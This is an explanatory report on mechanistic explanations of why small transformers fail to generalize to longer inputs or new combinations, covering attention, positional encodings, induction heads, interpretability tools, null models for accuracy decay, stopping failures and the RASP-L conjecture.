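# Mechanistic explanations of length and compositional generalization failures in transformers

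## Background: how a transformer handles sequences, and what counts as a mechanistic explanation

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers. Small transformers trained on exact tasks such as counting, copying, sorting or adding often do well on inputs like those in training but fail on inputs that are longer or that combine familiar parts in new ways. A mechanistic explanation of such a failure identifies the computation inside the network that led to the wrong answer and shows why the same computation gave right answers in training.

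Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written as strings such as 49+07=056. It reached 92.0 percent exact match, the share of test items on which the whole output is correct. On the same sums with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056, it scored 0.08 percent. Training had covered all 200 rules for adding two digits and a carry, so a missing arithmetic fact cannot explain the failure. Finding the cause requires looking at the parts of the network, because the accuracy figures alone do not show it.

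### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or, in Shintani's model, single characters. Each token gets a vector of numbers from a lookup table. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer updates the stream h in two steps:

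h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same small network to each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

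An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Take the token at position t. Each head computes a query vector q for it, and for every token j from the first up to t a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. (Tokens after t are off limits in GPT-style models, because of a restriction called the causal mask.) The head scores each token by sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

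aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

The head then takes the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₜvₜ, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 6, 3 and 0, the head returns about 4.73. The best-matching token gets the most weight, but the others still affect the average because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The weights also have to sum to one, so adding a fourth token with score 0 would lower the first weight from 0.67 to 0.61, an effect called attention dilution or dispersion.

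### How position enters

The attention formula does not refer to token order, so shuffling the three tokens in the example leaves the average unchanged. Most transformers therefore include a positional encoding, which supplies each token's place in the sequence. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues compared the main options in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023).

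Learned absolute encoding stores one vector per position in a table and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. Training adjusts these vectors along with the model's other weights, except for vectors at positions that no training input reached. Positions past the end of the table have no vector.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is θ per position, a query at position 9 rotates by 9θ and a key at position 6 by 6θ. Their dot product depends on position only through the difference, 3θ, so the same two vectors at positions 109 and 106 would get the same score. In practice, the model splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by a different angle per position.

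ALiBi (attention with linear biases) leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. The score becomes sⱼ − m(t − j), where each head has its own slope m. With m = 0.5 and the query at the third token, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the example become 1, 0.5 and 0. The weight on the first token falls from 0.67 to 0.51 as attention shifts towards more recent tokens.

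The last option is to have no positional encoding (NoPE). The causal mask still provides information about order. At position t, a head that attends evenly to every token the mask allows gives the start token a weight of 1/t, and an MLP can compute t from that weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single layer is enough to recover absolute positions by this method or an equivalent one.

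Open models have mostly used RoPE since 2022, according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), but not uniformly. BLOOM uses ALiBi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 apply RoPE to only part of each vector, and Kimi K3 uses a NoPE scheme in which a component called KDA supplies position implicitly. A result about one encoding in a toy model therefore may not apply to a given production model.

### Length, composition, and three separate questions

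Length generalization means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers usually test it by choosing a measure of length and a threshold L, training on inputs up to L and testing on inputs above it. Kazemnejad and colleagues state this setup formally, and for most of their tasks L was 20 and the test inputs went up to 40. The measure can be tokens, digits or steps of reasoning, and the choice affects which inputs count as longer. For example, Shintani's three-digit strings are longer than the training strings by character count, with twelve characters instead of nine, but they contain no larger numbers.

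Compositional generalization means correct performance on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. In SCAN, a standard benchmark, the model translates commands into actions. For example, "jump twice and run left" becomes JUMP JUMP TURN_LEFT RUN. The training data might include "jump twice" and "run left" many times but never the two together. The training range is the lengths and kinds of input that occurred in training.

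Length and compositional generalization overlap. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) treats longer addition as a compositional problem because the model has to apply one operation, adding two digits with a carry, repeatedly. A model that learned a separate rule for each position has no rule for the extra positions in a longer sum. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning a procedure that gives right answers on training inputs and wrong ones on other inputs of the same task.

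When a model fails outside its training range, there are three things to ask, and it is easy to answer one with evidence about another:

- Expressing: do any weights exist with which this architecture would carry out the right procedure?
- Learning: does training find such weights?
- Executing: does the trained model, with the weights it has, carry out the procedure on this particular input?

Work on transformers without positional encoding (NoPE) shows why we need separate evidence for what a model can express and what it learns. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that these models can represent both absolute positions and relative distances. They then trained such models and compared their attention patterns with those of models that had explicit encodings. The patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative bias, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends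 on distance, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encoding. Training therefore appears to have favoured relative distances, although similar attention patterns are only indirect evidence of a similar procedure.

Shintani's failure is partly a failure of learning. Adding the three-digit spellings to the training data raised exact match on them to 44 percent with the architecture unchanged, so the same architecture can do much better than 0.08 percent with different weights. A failure of execution is different, because a head with the same weights and, in a sense, the same procedure can put nearly all its attention on the right token in a string of 20 tokens but too little in a string of 200.

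### Tools for looking inside

In this report, a procedure is the step-by-step rule that a model's internal computation carries out on a set of inputs. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to carry out that procedure. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components such as heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Researchers have five common tools for finding a circuit, three that only observe the model and two that intervene in it.

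An attention map is a grid of a head's weights, showing how much each position attends to each earlier one. These maps are easy to compute and often suggest what a head does, but a large weight can move very little information, because a head with nothing to match may put its weight on a default token whose value vector is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues also caution that attention patterns on a single text are weak evidence of how a head behaves in general.

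A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read some quantity from the activations, such as the number of items counted so far. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. A flexible enough probe may compute the quantity itself, so careful researchers also train the probe on random labels as a baseline. Probes matter here because they can reveal readout failures, in which the model gives a wrong answer although the right value can be read from its activations.

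The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there. It shows roughly where a prediction forms. However, intermediate layers may store information in a format that the unembedding matrix can't decode, so an uninterpretable result doesn't necessarily mean the layer lacks the information.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or an average and measures what changes. If the behaviour breaks, something depended on the component. The behaviour may survive even if the component normally produces it, because another component can take over. Ablation can also reveal a second mechanism. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated heads that copy single tokens and found that language models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word, because other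 heads were still copying whole words by meaning.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: a clean one, a corrupt one on an altered input, and a third that repeats one of these with an activation taken from the other. For example, the clean input might be 49+07= and the corrupt one 41+07=. If moving one head's activation from the corrupt run into the clean run changes the answer from 056 to 048, that head carries information about the units digit. Patching in this direction tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. The main weakness is that replacing activations with zeros, averages or activations from other inputs can lead to different circuits for the same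 model and task.

### A worked example: the induction head

The induction head is probably the best-understood circuit in transformers, and it does a simple kind of copying. If a token occurred earlier in the text, the circuit predicts whatever followed it then. Take the string

k d m k

for which the prediction should be d. Two heads in different layers do the work.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at d now also holds the information "preceded by k", and the stream at m holds "preceded by d".
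2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the final k from the token k itself. It forms its keys from the "preceded by" information. The query matches the key at position 2, so most of the attention weight goes to d.
3. The value at position 2 carries the identity of d. The head writes it into the residual stream at the last position, which raises the logit of d.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys come from tokens shifted one place back. This shift is why the circuit needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that d and the second k initially share no information, so an earlier step has to link them. More training would not remove this requirement, because it reflects a limit on what a one-layer model of this kind can express.

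Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. Random tokens make the test demanding because statistics about which words usually go together can't help. When they removed these heads from small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

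Elhage and colleagues note that a model with position vectors in its residual stream can use a second algorithm, which retrieves the position of the earlier k, adds one, and attends to that position. The two algorithms give the same output on short strings, but they may differ at positions that training never covered.

### How far a finding reaches

To find a circuit, researchers build a dataset that represents a task and search for components that reproduce the model's behaviour on it. This search gives no information about inputs outside the dataset, which Barez and colleagues list among the standard pitfalls. A circuit that suffices on test examples may miss edge cases and backup routes, and may compute differently on other inputs that involve the same behaviour. They estimate that even within the dataset, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

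*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the same worry about single variables. A quantity that researchers find inside a model might exist only on the narrow set of inputs they used to find it, and more powerful search methods overfit more easily. Makou and colleagues cite a real case from work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which a well-known circuit for deciding which person in a sentence is the indirect object fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

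Repeating the search on new inputs and comparing the circuits is not a reliable way to settle the matter. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. Makou and colleagues found much the same on a copying task close to the one above. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. So two different circuits can carry out the same procedure. However, the inputs varied in how common the tokens were, so the result does not show that a circuit found on short strings still works on long ones.

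A usable explanation therefore has to specify the inputs on which the described procedure is claimed to determine the model's output, and the error rate allowed. For an induction head, these inputs might be random strings of up to 500 tokens in which the last token has occurred exactly once before, with an allowed error rate of 1%. The explanation would not cover a string of 5,000 tokens, or one in which the last token has occurred twice before and was followed by a different token each time. Those cases would need separate tests.

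## Isolating what fails before explaining it

Exact match marks an output wrong if any token is wrong, so long outputs score worse than short ones even when the model handles every token equally well. A score that falls as inputs get longer therefore does not by itself show that the model's procedure has changed. Before looking for a circuit, a researcher has to work out how much of the fall comes from this scoring rule and which part of the task accounts for the rest.

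### The fall that a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model gets each output token right with probability q, regardless of the token's position and of any earlier errors. All L tokens are then right with probability q^L. For q = 0.99:

| Output length L | Exact match q^L |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

The mechanism is the same in every row, even though this looks like a collapse on a graph. q^L is therefore a useful null model, the result to expect if the mechanism doesn't change with length.

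The same arithmetic can make small differences between models look large. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that a model with per-token accuracy q has a success rate of s at a length of about ln(s)/ln(q). For a success rate of one half, this length is 69 tokens when q = 0.99 and 693 tokens when q = 0.999. The second model would seem to generalize ten times as far, although the two differ by less than one error per hundred tokens.

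Applying the null model means estimating q on lengths inside the training range, using it to predict exact match at longer lengths, and comparing the prediction with the measured score. A single average q can mislead because some tokens are harder than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small set of key tokens whose number grows more slowly than the output. If so, accuracy falls more slowly than q^L. When the hard tokens are known, such as digits that depend on a carry, estimating a separate q for them is better.

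### Where the first error falls

Two models can have the same exact-match accuracy and fail in different ways. Suppose model A has a 1 percent error rate at every position, while model B makes no errors up to position 60 and then errs on 2.5 percent of tokens. Both get about 37 of 100 outputs right at length 100. But about 45 of model A's outputs contain an error in the first 60 tokens, where model B makes none.

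Plotting the hazard at each output position shows whether errors become more frequent as the output goes on. The hazard at position t is the share of outputs that go wrong at t, among those that were right up to then. Exact match at length L is the product of (1 − hazard) over all L positions, so a constant hazard of 1 − q gives q^L, and a rising hazard makes exact match fall faster. The hazard can rise because the same computation gets less reliable. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found this in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. On very long tasks, the internal states that carried the computation degraded, and the models did little to correct the resulting errors. Comparing the hazard at the same position across outputs of different total length is also useful. If errors at position 5 become more common when the whole task is longer, something about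 the longer input is already interfering near the start. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) uses a coarser version of this check, reporting accuracy for each quarter of the output alongside exact match, at up to five times the training length.

A real break is usually easy to see. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a transformer learned to track a changing state over sequences of up to 20 steps. Its accuracy was 0.99 at length 20, 0.868 at 22, 0.527 at 23, 0.088 at 25 and zero at 30. If 0.99 is the chance of getting all 20 steps right, the null model predicts 0.985 at length 30. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found the same pattern on a similar task, where accuracy was near-perfect up to a cutoff close to the training length and then dropped steeply.

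A fall steeper than q^L is still not proof of a new procedure, because small errors can add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three large reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including addition and list reversal, and found that the constant-rate formula fitted badly. They assume instead that slight inaccuracies in attention accumulate over the context, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. If errors can go in two directions, their formula reduces to

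accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. Accuracy stays near 1 for a while and then drops, with the same r throughout. The formula fitted most of their data well, with systematic deviations in some cases and one outright failure.

This gives a second, stricter null model. If r is set so that accuracy is 0.99 at length 20, the predicted accuracy is 0.95 at length 25 and 0.87 at length 30. The state-tracking transformer scored 0.088 and zero at those lengths, so gradually accumulating noise of this kind doesn't explain its failure either.

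### Supplying the correct prefix

There are two ways to score a model that writes its output one token at a time. In free generation, the model predicts each token given the tokens it has already written. In teacher forcing, it predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens.

If the model always outputs its top prediction, the two methods agree up to the first error, because until then the prefixes are identical. Exact match on the whole output is therefore the same under both, as long as both score the prediction of where the output ends. After the first error, the model in free generation continues from a wrong prefix, unlike the prefixes it usually had in training. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem, which is usually called exposure bias. A rising error rate late in free generation may therefore come from these wrong prefixes rather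 than from length.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of task length from the effect of a model's earlier errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored each update against the model's own previous total, so that one error did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value in the smaller models and almost perfect in the largest. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy in both the smaller and the largest models. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this sensitivity to past errors, but Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason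 step by step did.

Supplying the prefix can also hide a failure. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes models that write intermediate steps before an answer. If the correct steps are supplied, a model could get every answer right even if it predicts some of those steps incorrectly, so only free generation shows whether it can solve the task unaided.

### Changing one thing at a time

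Longer test inputs usually differ from training inputs in more than length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, shows how much these other differences can matter. Five small language models had to recall a four-digit code attached to a noun from one sentence in a long context. Liu changed only the surrounding text, keeping the total length and the sentence's position fixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 at 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler sentences attached codes to nouns in the same format.

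Most of that loss came from sentences that gave the same noun a different code. Liu drew nouns at random from a list of 51, so the average number of these conflicts rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. A researcher who sampled longer contexts without controlling for these conflicts would have attributed the drop in accuracy to length.

Hiding the filler is not a safe alternative, because masking can itself lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to the filler but left the position numbers unchanged. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone does harm. But when Liu applied the same method to the recall task, accuracy dropped to about 0.5, although the same filler barely affected accuracy when left visible. This is probably because masking leaves a long gap in the positions,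 which did not occur in training. Whether length alone does harm is still unsettled for reasoning tasks. Results can also depend on the choice of visible filler, so it is worth testing more than one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of whitespace cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5.

Experiments should also vary the number of tokens separately from the number of items to process. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) padded each item in a list from about 136 to 326 tokens without adding items. Success rates stayed broadly similar, so token count alone probably does not explain why the models did worse on lists with more items.

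Layout needs its own test set, with the same problems written differently, as in Shintani's sums with an extra leading zero.

Controlling for content statistics means drawing short and long inputs from the same distribution. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives an extreme case in which short strings use one set of symbols and long strings use another. No training length would be enough in that case, because the training data never includes the second set. Even under the same sampling rule, a test's contents can change with length, as the conflicts in Liu's filler did.

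Tokenization can change with length too, because a tokenizer may split long numbers into chunks that don't align with those of short ones. Experiments on small models avoid this by using one token per character. Sinha and colleagues limited the problem in language models by using common five-letter words and numbers of at most two digits. All these comparisons need several random seeds, since *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found that runs with almost identical training loss differed widely on longer sums.

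### Failures to stop

A model ends its output by producing a special end token. If it produces the right content but stops too early or too late, its exact-match score is zero. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated producing the right content from stopping at the right point by supplying the output length. They set the probability of the end token to zero, let the model write past the correct length, and cut the output at the best point when scoring it. They also trained models without an end token.

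On SCAN, the benchmark that turns commands into actions, their transformers gave these exact-match scores on outputs longer than the training cutoff:

| Training cutoff | Normal scoring | Length supplied | Trained without end token, length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 40 actions | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At the 40-action cutoff, almost all of the failure comes from stopping at the wrong point. At the 22-action cutoff, nearly half of the outputs are still wrong when the length is supplied, so the model also gets the content wrong. Training without an end token, unlike supplying the length, can change what the model learns. Newman and colleagues found that learning to predict the end of a sequence made recurrent networks' internal states track position in a way that broke down on longer sequences.

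### The RASP-L conjecture and a large test of it

Stopping failures complicated a test of one of the best-known predictions about length generalization. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can compute. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, defined a restricted version, RASP-L, which has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing two or moving to the next. They conjectured that a transformer trained until it masters its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

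1. A single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express that next-token rule.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it while failing elsewhere.

They found that transformers generalized on four tasks with short programs but not on three without them. They present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that trained weights resemble the program.

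*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested it on many more tasks. Cheng combined RASP-L operations automatically and kept the shortest program from each group that gave the same outputs, which left 1,382 tasks. The programs had one to seven levels of nested operations. Cheng took up to 30 tasks per level, favouring those with varied outputs, and trained six-layer transformers on the resulting 137. Each task had 10,000 training examples, each pairing a string of 0s and 1s with an output of the same length.

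The models were almost perfect within the training range. Average exact match was close to zero at lengths 21–30, 41–50 and 91–100. In 13 percent of cases, however, the model produced the right content and then failed to stop. One task, finding the most frequent symbol in a string, shows the effect clearly:

| Required output | Lengths 41–50 | Lengths 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol once | 0.98 | 0.92 |
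| The symbol repeated to the input's length | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the length supplied | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The model could still find the symbol in much longer strings, but it could not stop after the right number of repeats, where the last few tokens do not indicate that the end has been reached.

Cheng then retrained the models without an end token and supplied the output length for all tasks. Only the tasks with six levels of nesting improved, and their outputs were unusually repetitive. A model can score well on such outputs by repeating one symbol, so a fair comparison would include the score of a constant answer. Scores on the other tasks stayed near zero, so errors in when to stop do not explain most of the failures.

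Cheng concludes that the results contradict the conjecture, but they contradict only a loose version of it, in which any short RASP-L program for turning one string into another is enough for length generalization. The conjecture itself concerns the rule for predicting the next token, which can be very different. For example, flipping every bit of a string takes one RASP-L operation. But a model that writes the flipped string after the input has to find the seventh input symbol when it writes the seventh output symbol, and it can't identify that position by its content when the only symbols are 0 and 1. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues had already classed copying two-symbol strings as a task without a short program, and they found that length generalization failed on it.

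The thesis has other weaknesses as a test. Its code lets operations look at later positions, which RASP-L forbids. The thesis also gives the training lengths as 21 to 30 in one place but treats lengths up to 20 as the training range in another. The inconsistency matters because Zhou and colleagues found that a wide range of training lengths was crucial.

There are better reasons to doubt that short programs are sufficient. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that the existence of a short program does not mean training will find it, especially in a large model that starts from random weights. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about a related language, C-RASP, but the guarantee applies to an idealized form of training. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses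 a family of parity tasks that C-RASP can express but on which transformers fail to generalize in experiments. It explains that the guarantee may require an astronomically large number of training examples.

### Controls that need no computation

A control task has the same input or output length as the real task but leaves out the computation. If the model passes the control and fails the real task, the researcher can rule out the simpler explanation that the model can't handle that length.

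| Control at matched length | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Recite the input | That the rule failed, when the model could not retrieve the input |
| Look up one value per turn, with no running total | That updating the total failed, when lookup in a long context did |
| Write one given symbol n times, then stop | That the content was wrong, when only the stopping point was |
| Copy out a full-length answer given in the prompt | That the model could not work out the answer, when it could not write one of that length or format |

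Du and colleagues asked models to recite the same problems they were asked to solve. With 30,000 tokens of added text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Failure to retrieve the problem therefore cannot explain most of the drop. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add numbers. Models got slowly worse at keeping a running total of numbers given to them directly, and did worse still when they had to combine this with lookup.

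They also counted answers in the wrong format, which were generally about a tenth of the total. Qwen3-8B had more, partly because it wrote out the whole sum in the space reserved for the result. A failed control is harder to interpret than a passed one. Recitation, for example, is itself a copying task, and a model may fail at it for reasons unrelated to the task under study.

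## Testing whether positional encoding causes the failure

Longer inputs put tokens at positions, and at distances from one another, that never occurred in training. If a model passes the control tasks but fails the real one at greater lengths, position is a plausible cause. The model's positional encoding determines what is new to it at these lengths and which test can reveal it.

### What is new beyond the training range

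If a model with learned absolute encoding is trained on inputs of up to 20 tokens, the vector for position 21 keeps its random initial value, which enters every query, key and value at that position. Positions within the trained range can also cause problems. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that longer inputs change which tokens occur at which positions. For example, a separator that was always at positions 5 to 10 in training may be at position 18 in a longer input.

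RoPE can encode any position because it doesn't use a fixed-size table, but longer inputs still produce rotation angles that didn't occur in training. In the usual setup, the fastest pair of coordinates turns by 1 radian per position, so it completes a circle about every six positions. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians per position covers at most 0.19 radians in training, where the maximum distance is 19, but reaches 2 radians at distance 200. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) add in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* that the rotations in conventional RoPE never repeat exactly, so a new distance always brings a new combination of angles.

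ALiBi's penalty keeps growing with distance. With a slope of 0.05, the penalty at distance 19 is 0.95, which multiplies a token's attention weight relative to an unpenalized token by about 0.39. At distance 200, the penalty is 10 and the factor is about 0.00005. On inputs this long, a head that compared all the tokens in a training input effectively compares only the recent ones.

When a NoPE model infers position t from an attention weight of 1/t, neighbouring positions become harder to distinguish as t grows. The weights at positions 20 and 21 differ by 0.0024, and those at 200 and 201 by 0.000025.

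### A look-back that stays fixed and one that grows

Whether positional encoding causes a head to fail on longer inputs depends on how the head uses position. For example, a previous-token head might give a score of 10 to the token one place back and 0 to every other token. At position 20, its attention weight on the previous token is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 19), or about 0.999, and at position 200 it is still about 0.991. The head relies only on a distance of one token, which occurred in every training example.

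An attention head that has to find the middle token of an odd-length string, starting from the last token, must look back 10 places in a string of 21 tokens and 20 places in a string of 41. If training stopped at 21 tokens, the head learned to favour distances from 0 to 10, each for a different string length. Training never raised the score at distance 20, so the head has no learned preference for the middle token of the 41-token string. It may instead attend 10 places back or spread its attention.

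The positional encoding determines how easily the first head keeps working at later positions. RoPE and ALiBi make attention scores depend on distance, so a head that learns to attend to the previous token also does so at later positions. With learned absolute position vectors, it can do this only at positions that appeared in training. Without positional encoding (NoPE), the head can't score tokens by distance directly and has to rely on position information from earlier layers.

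Jerad and colleagues found a matching pattern when they trained RoPE models with seven different bases, which set how fast the pairs rotate. Recognizing strings that end in "a" requires looking back one place from the end marker. On this task, RoPE models stayed perfect up to longer lengths than NoPE models at six of the seven bases. RoPE did worse than NoPE at every base on recognizing strings that start with "a", where the relevant token gets further away as the string grows.

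### Changing positions while keeping the content

The most direct test is to shift a short input that the model already solves to later positions, for example by running a 10-token input at positions 101 to 110 instead of 1 to 10. The length stays the same, so if a model with absolute position vectors now fails, unfamiliar position vectors are enough to make it fail. If it still succeeds, those vectors are probably not the problem.

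The same method can't test RoPE or ALiBi, because a uniform shift leaves every distance between tokens unchanged. For these encodings, the researcher can add 100 to the position numbers in the second half of the input, which creates a gap between the halves. A failure then shows that the model is sensitive to the longer distances, but the gap itself may contribute because it is unusual, as Liu's masking experiment showed. Trying small gaps first helps the researcher see whether any gap at all does harm. A NoPE model has no position numbers to change. The researcher can move the content by adding tokens in front of it, but those tokens also compete for attention.

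Another test for models with RoPE is position interpolation, which scales position numbers down to fit the training range. In the 41-token string, halving the numbers makes the middle token appear 10 places back instead of 20, a distance the middle-token head was trained on. But it also puts the previous token half a place back, a distance the previous-token head was never trained on. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), interpolation works when the relevant distances in long inputs are roughly stretched versions of those in training, and can fail otherwise. An improvement therefore suggests that stretched distances caused the failure, but positional encoding may still be the cause if there is no improvement.

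A third option is to retrain the model with randomized positions. The simplest method adds a random offset to all the position numbers in each training input, so that short inputs also train the vectors for later positions. Golowich and colleagues describe a variant called PoSE, which cuts each sequence in two and gives each part a random starting position, with the second part after the first. This trains the model on long distances between tokens as well as high positions.

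If retraining helps, lack of exposure was probably part of the problem, although the new model may have learned a different procedure. A continued failure is easier to interpret. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* used random offsets for all its models with absolute position vectors. These models had vectors for at least 150 positions but trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They still failed at lengths 101 to 150 on parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, and untrained vectors can't explain those failures.

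To find the heads responsible, the researcher can swap position vectors while leaving the tokens in place. For RoPE, this means swapping the rotation angles of two keys. A head attends by position if its attention moves with the swapped position, and by content if its attention stays on the token. The researcher can then use the shift test to check whether a head causes the error, by running the same input at familiar and unfamiliar positions and copying that head's attention weights from the first run into the second. If this restores the correct answer, the head's response to position accounts for the failure on this input.

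### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned the swap into a pair of scores. They divide the input into blocks, exchange two blocks and compare the head's attention before and after. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on block 3 and 0.1 on block 7:

| Weights on places 3 and 7 after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
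|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 (attention stayed with the place) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 (attention moved with the content) | 0.25 | 1 |

Each score is a weighted average of cosine similarities over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention. The 2025 paper proves that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic on the same input only if it scores all the earlier tokens equally. High values on both scores therefore indicate a head that spreads its attention evenly.

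The labels describe how a head behaves on a particular input. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, symbolic behaviour dominated when the question concerned the first of 256 name-and-colour pairs, and the balance gradually reversed as the question moved towards the last pair. A test therefore has to score heads on the long inputs that fail as well as on short ones. A head labelled symbolic can still depend on position. A NoPE head always counts as symbolic because its scores depend only on the vectors it receives, but earlier layers may have added positional information to those vectors.

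In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used the scores to predict which of two similar tasks models would still solve on longer inputs. In the number task, the model moves back the number of places given by the last number. If it lands on another number, it moves again, until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter determines which pair to visit next. The researchers trained 12-layer RoPE models, with one head per layer, on sequences of 17 tokens. Accuracy peaked once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number task needed both kinds of head, while the letter task needed only symbolic heads.

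They then lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the front, which left the relevant tokens at the same distances from the end. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90 percent up to length 850. The model barely generalized on the number task.

This result complicates the example of the previous-token head, because the number task also failed without requiring any new look-back distance. The construction in the 2026 paper suggests why. If a head uses a single rotation angle θ to find the token k places back, the token at distance d gets a score of

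cos((d − k)θ)

The right token scores 1, but tokens at other distances also score close to 1 whenever (d − k)θ is near a whole number of full turns. In a longer input, some token will score even closer to 1. For inputs of length n, the gap between the best and second-best scores is at most 2π²/n², which is about 0.002 at length 100. The corresponding limit for the letter task, with a slow rotation taken from the trained model, is about 0.13.

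These are upper limits for idealized heads. A trained head can multiply its scores and combine several angles, so the formula explains why the number task is more fragile but doesn't give the length at which a real model will fail. Attention dilution affects both tasks, so it would not explain the difference between them on its own, although it does more harm when the gap is small.

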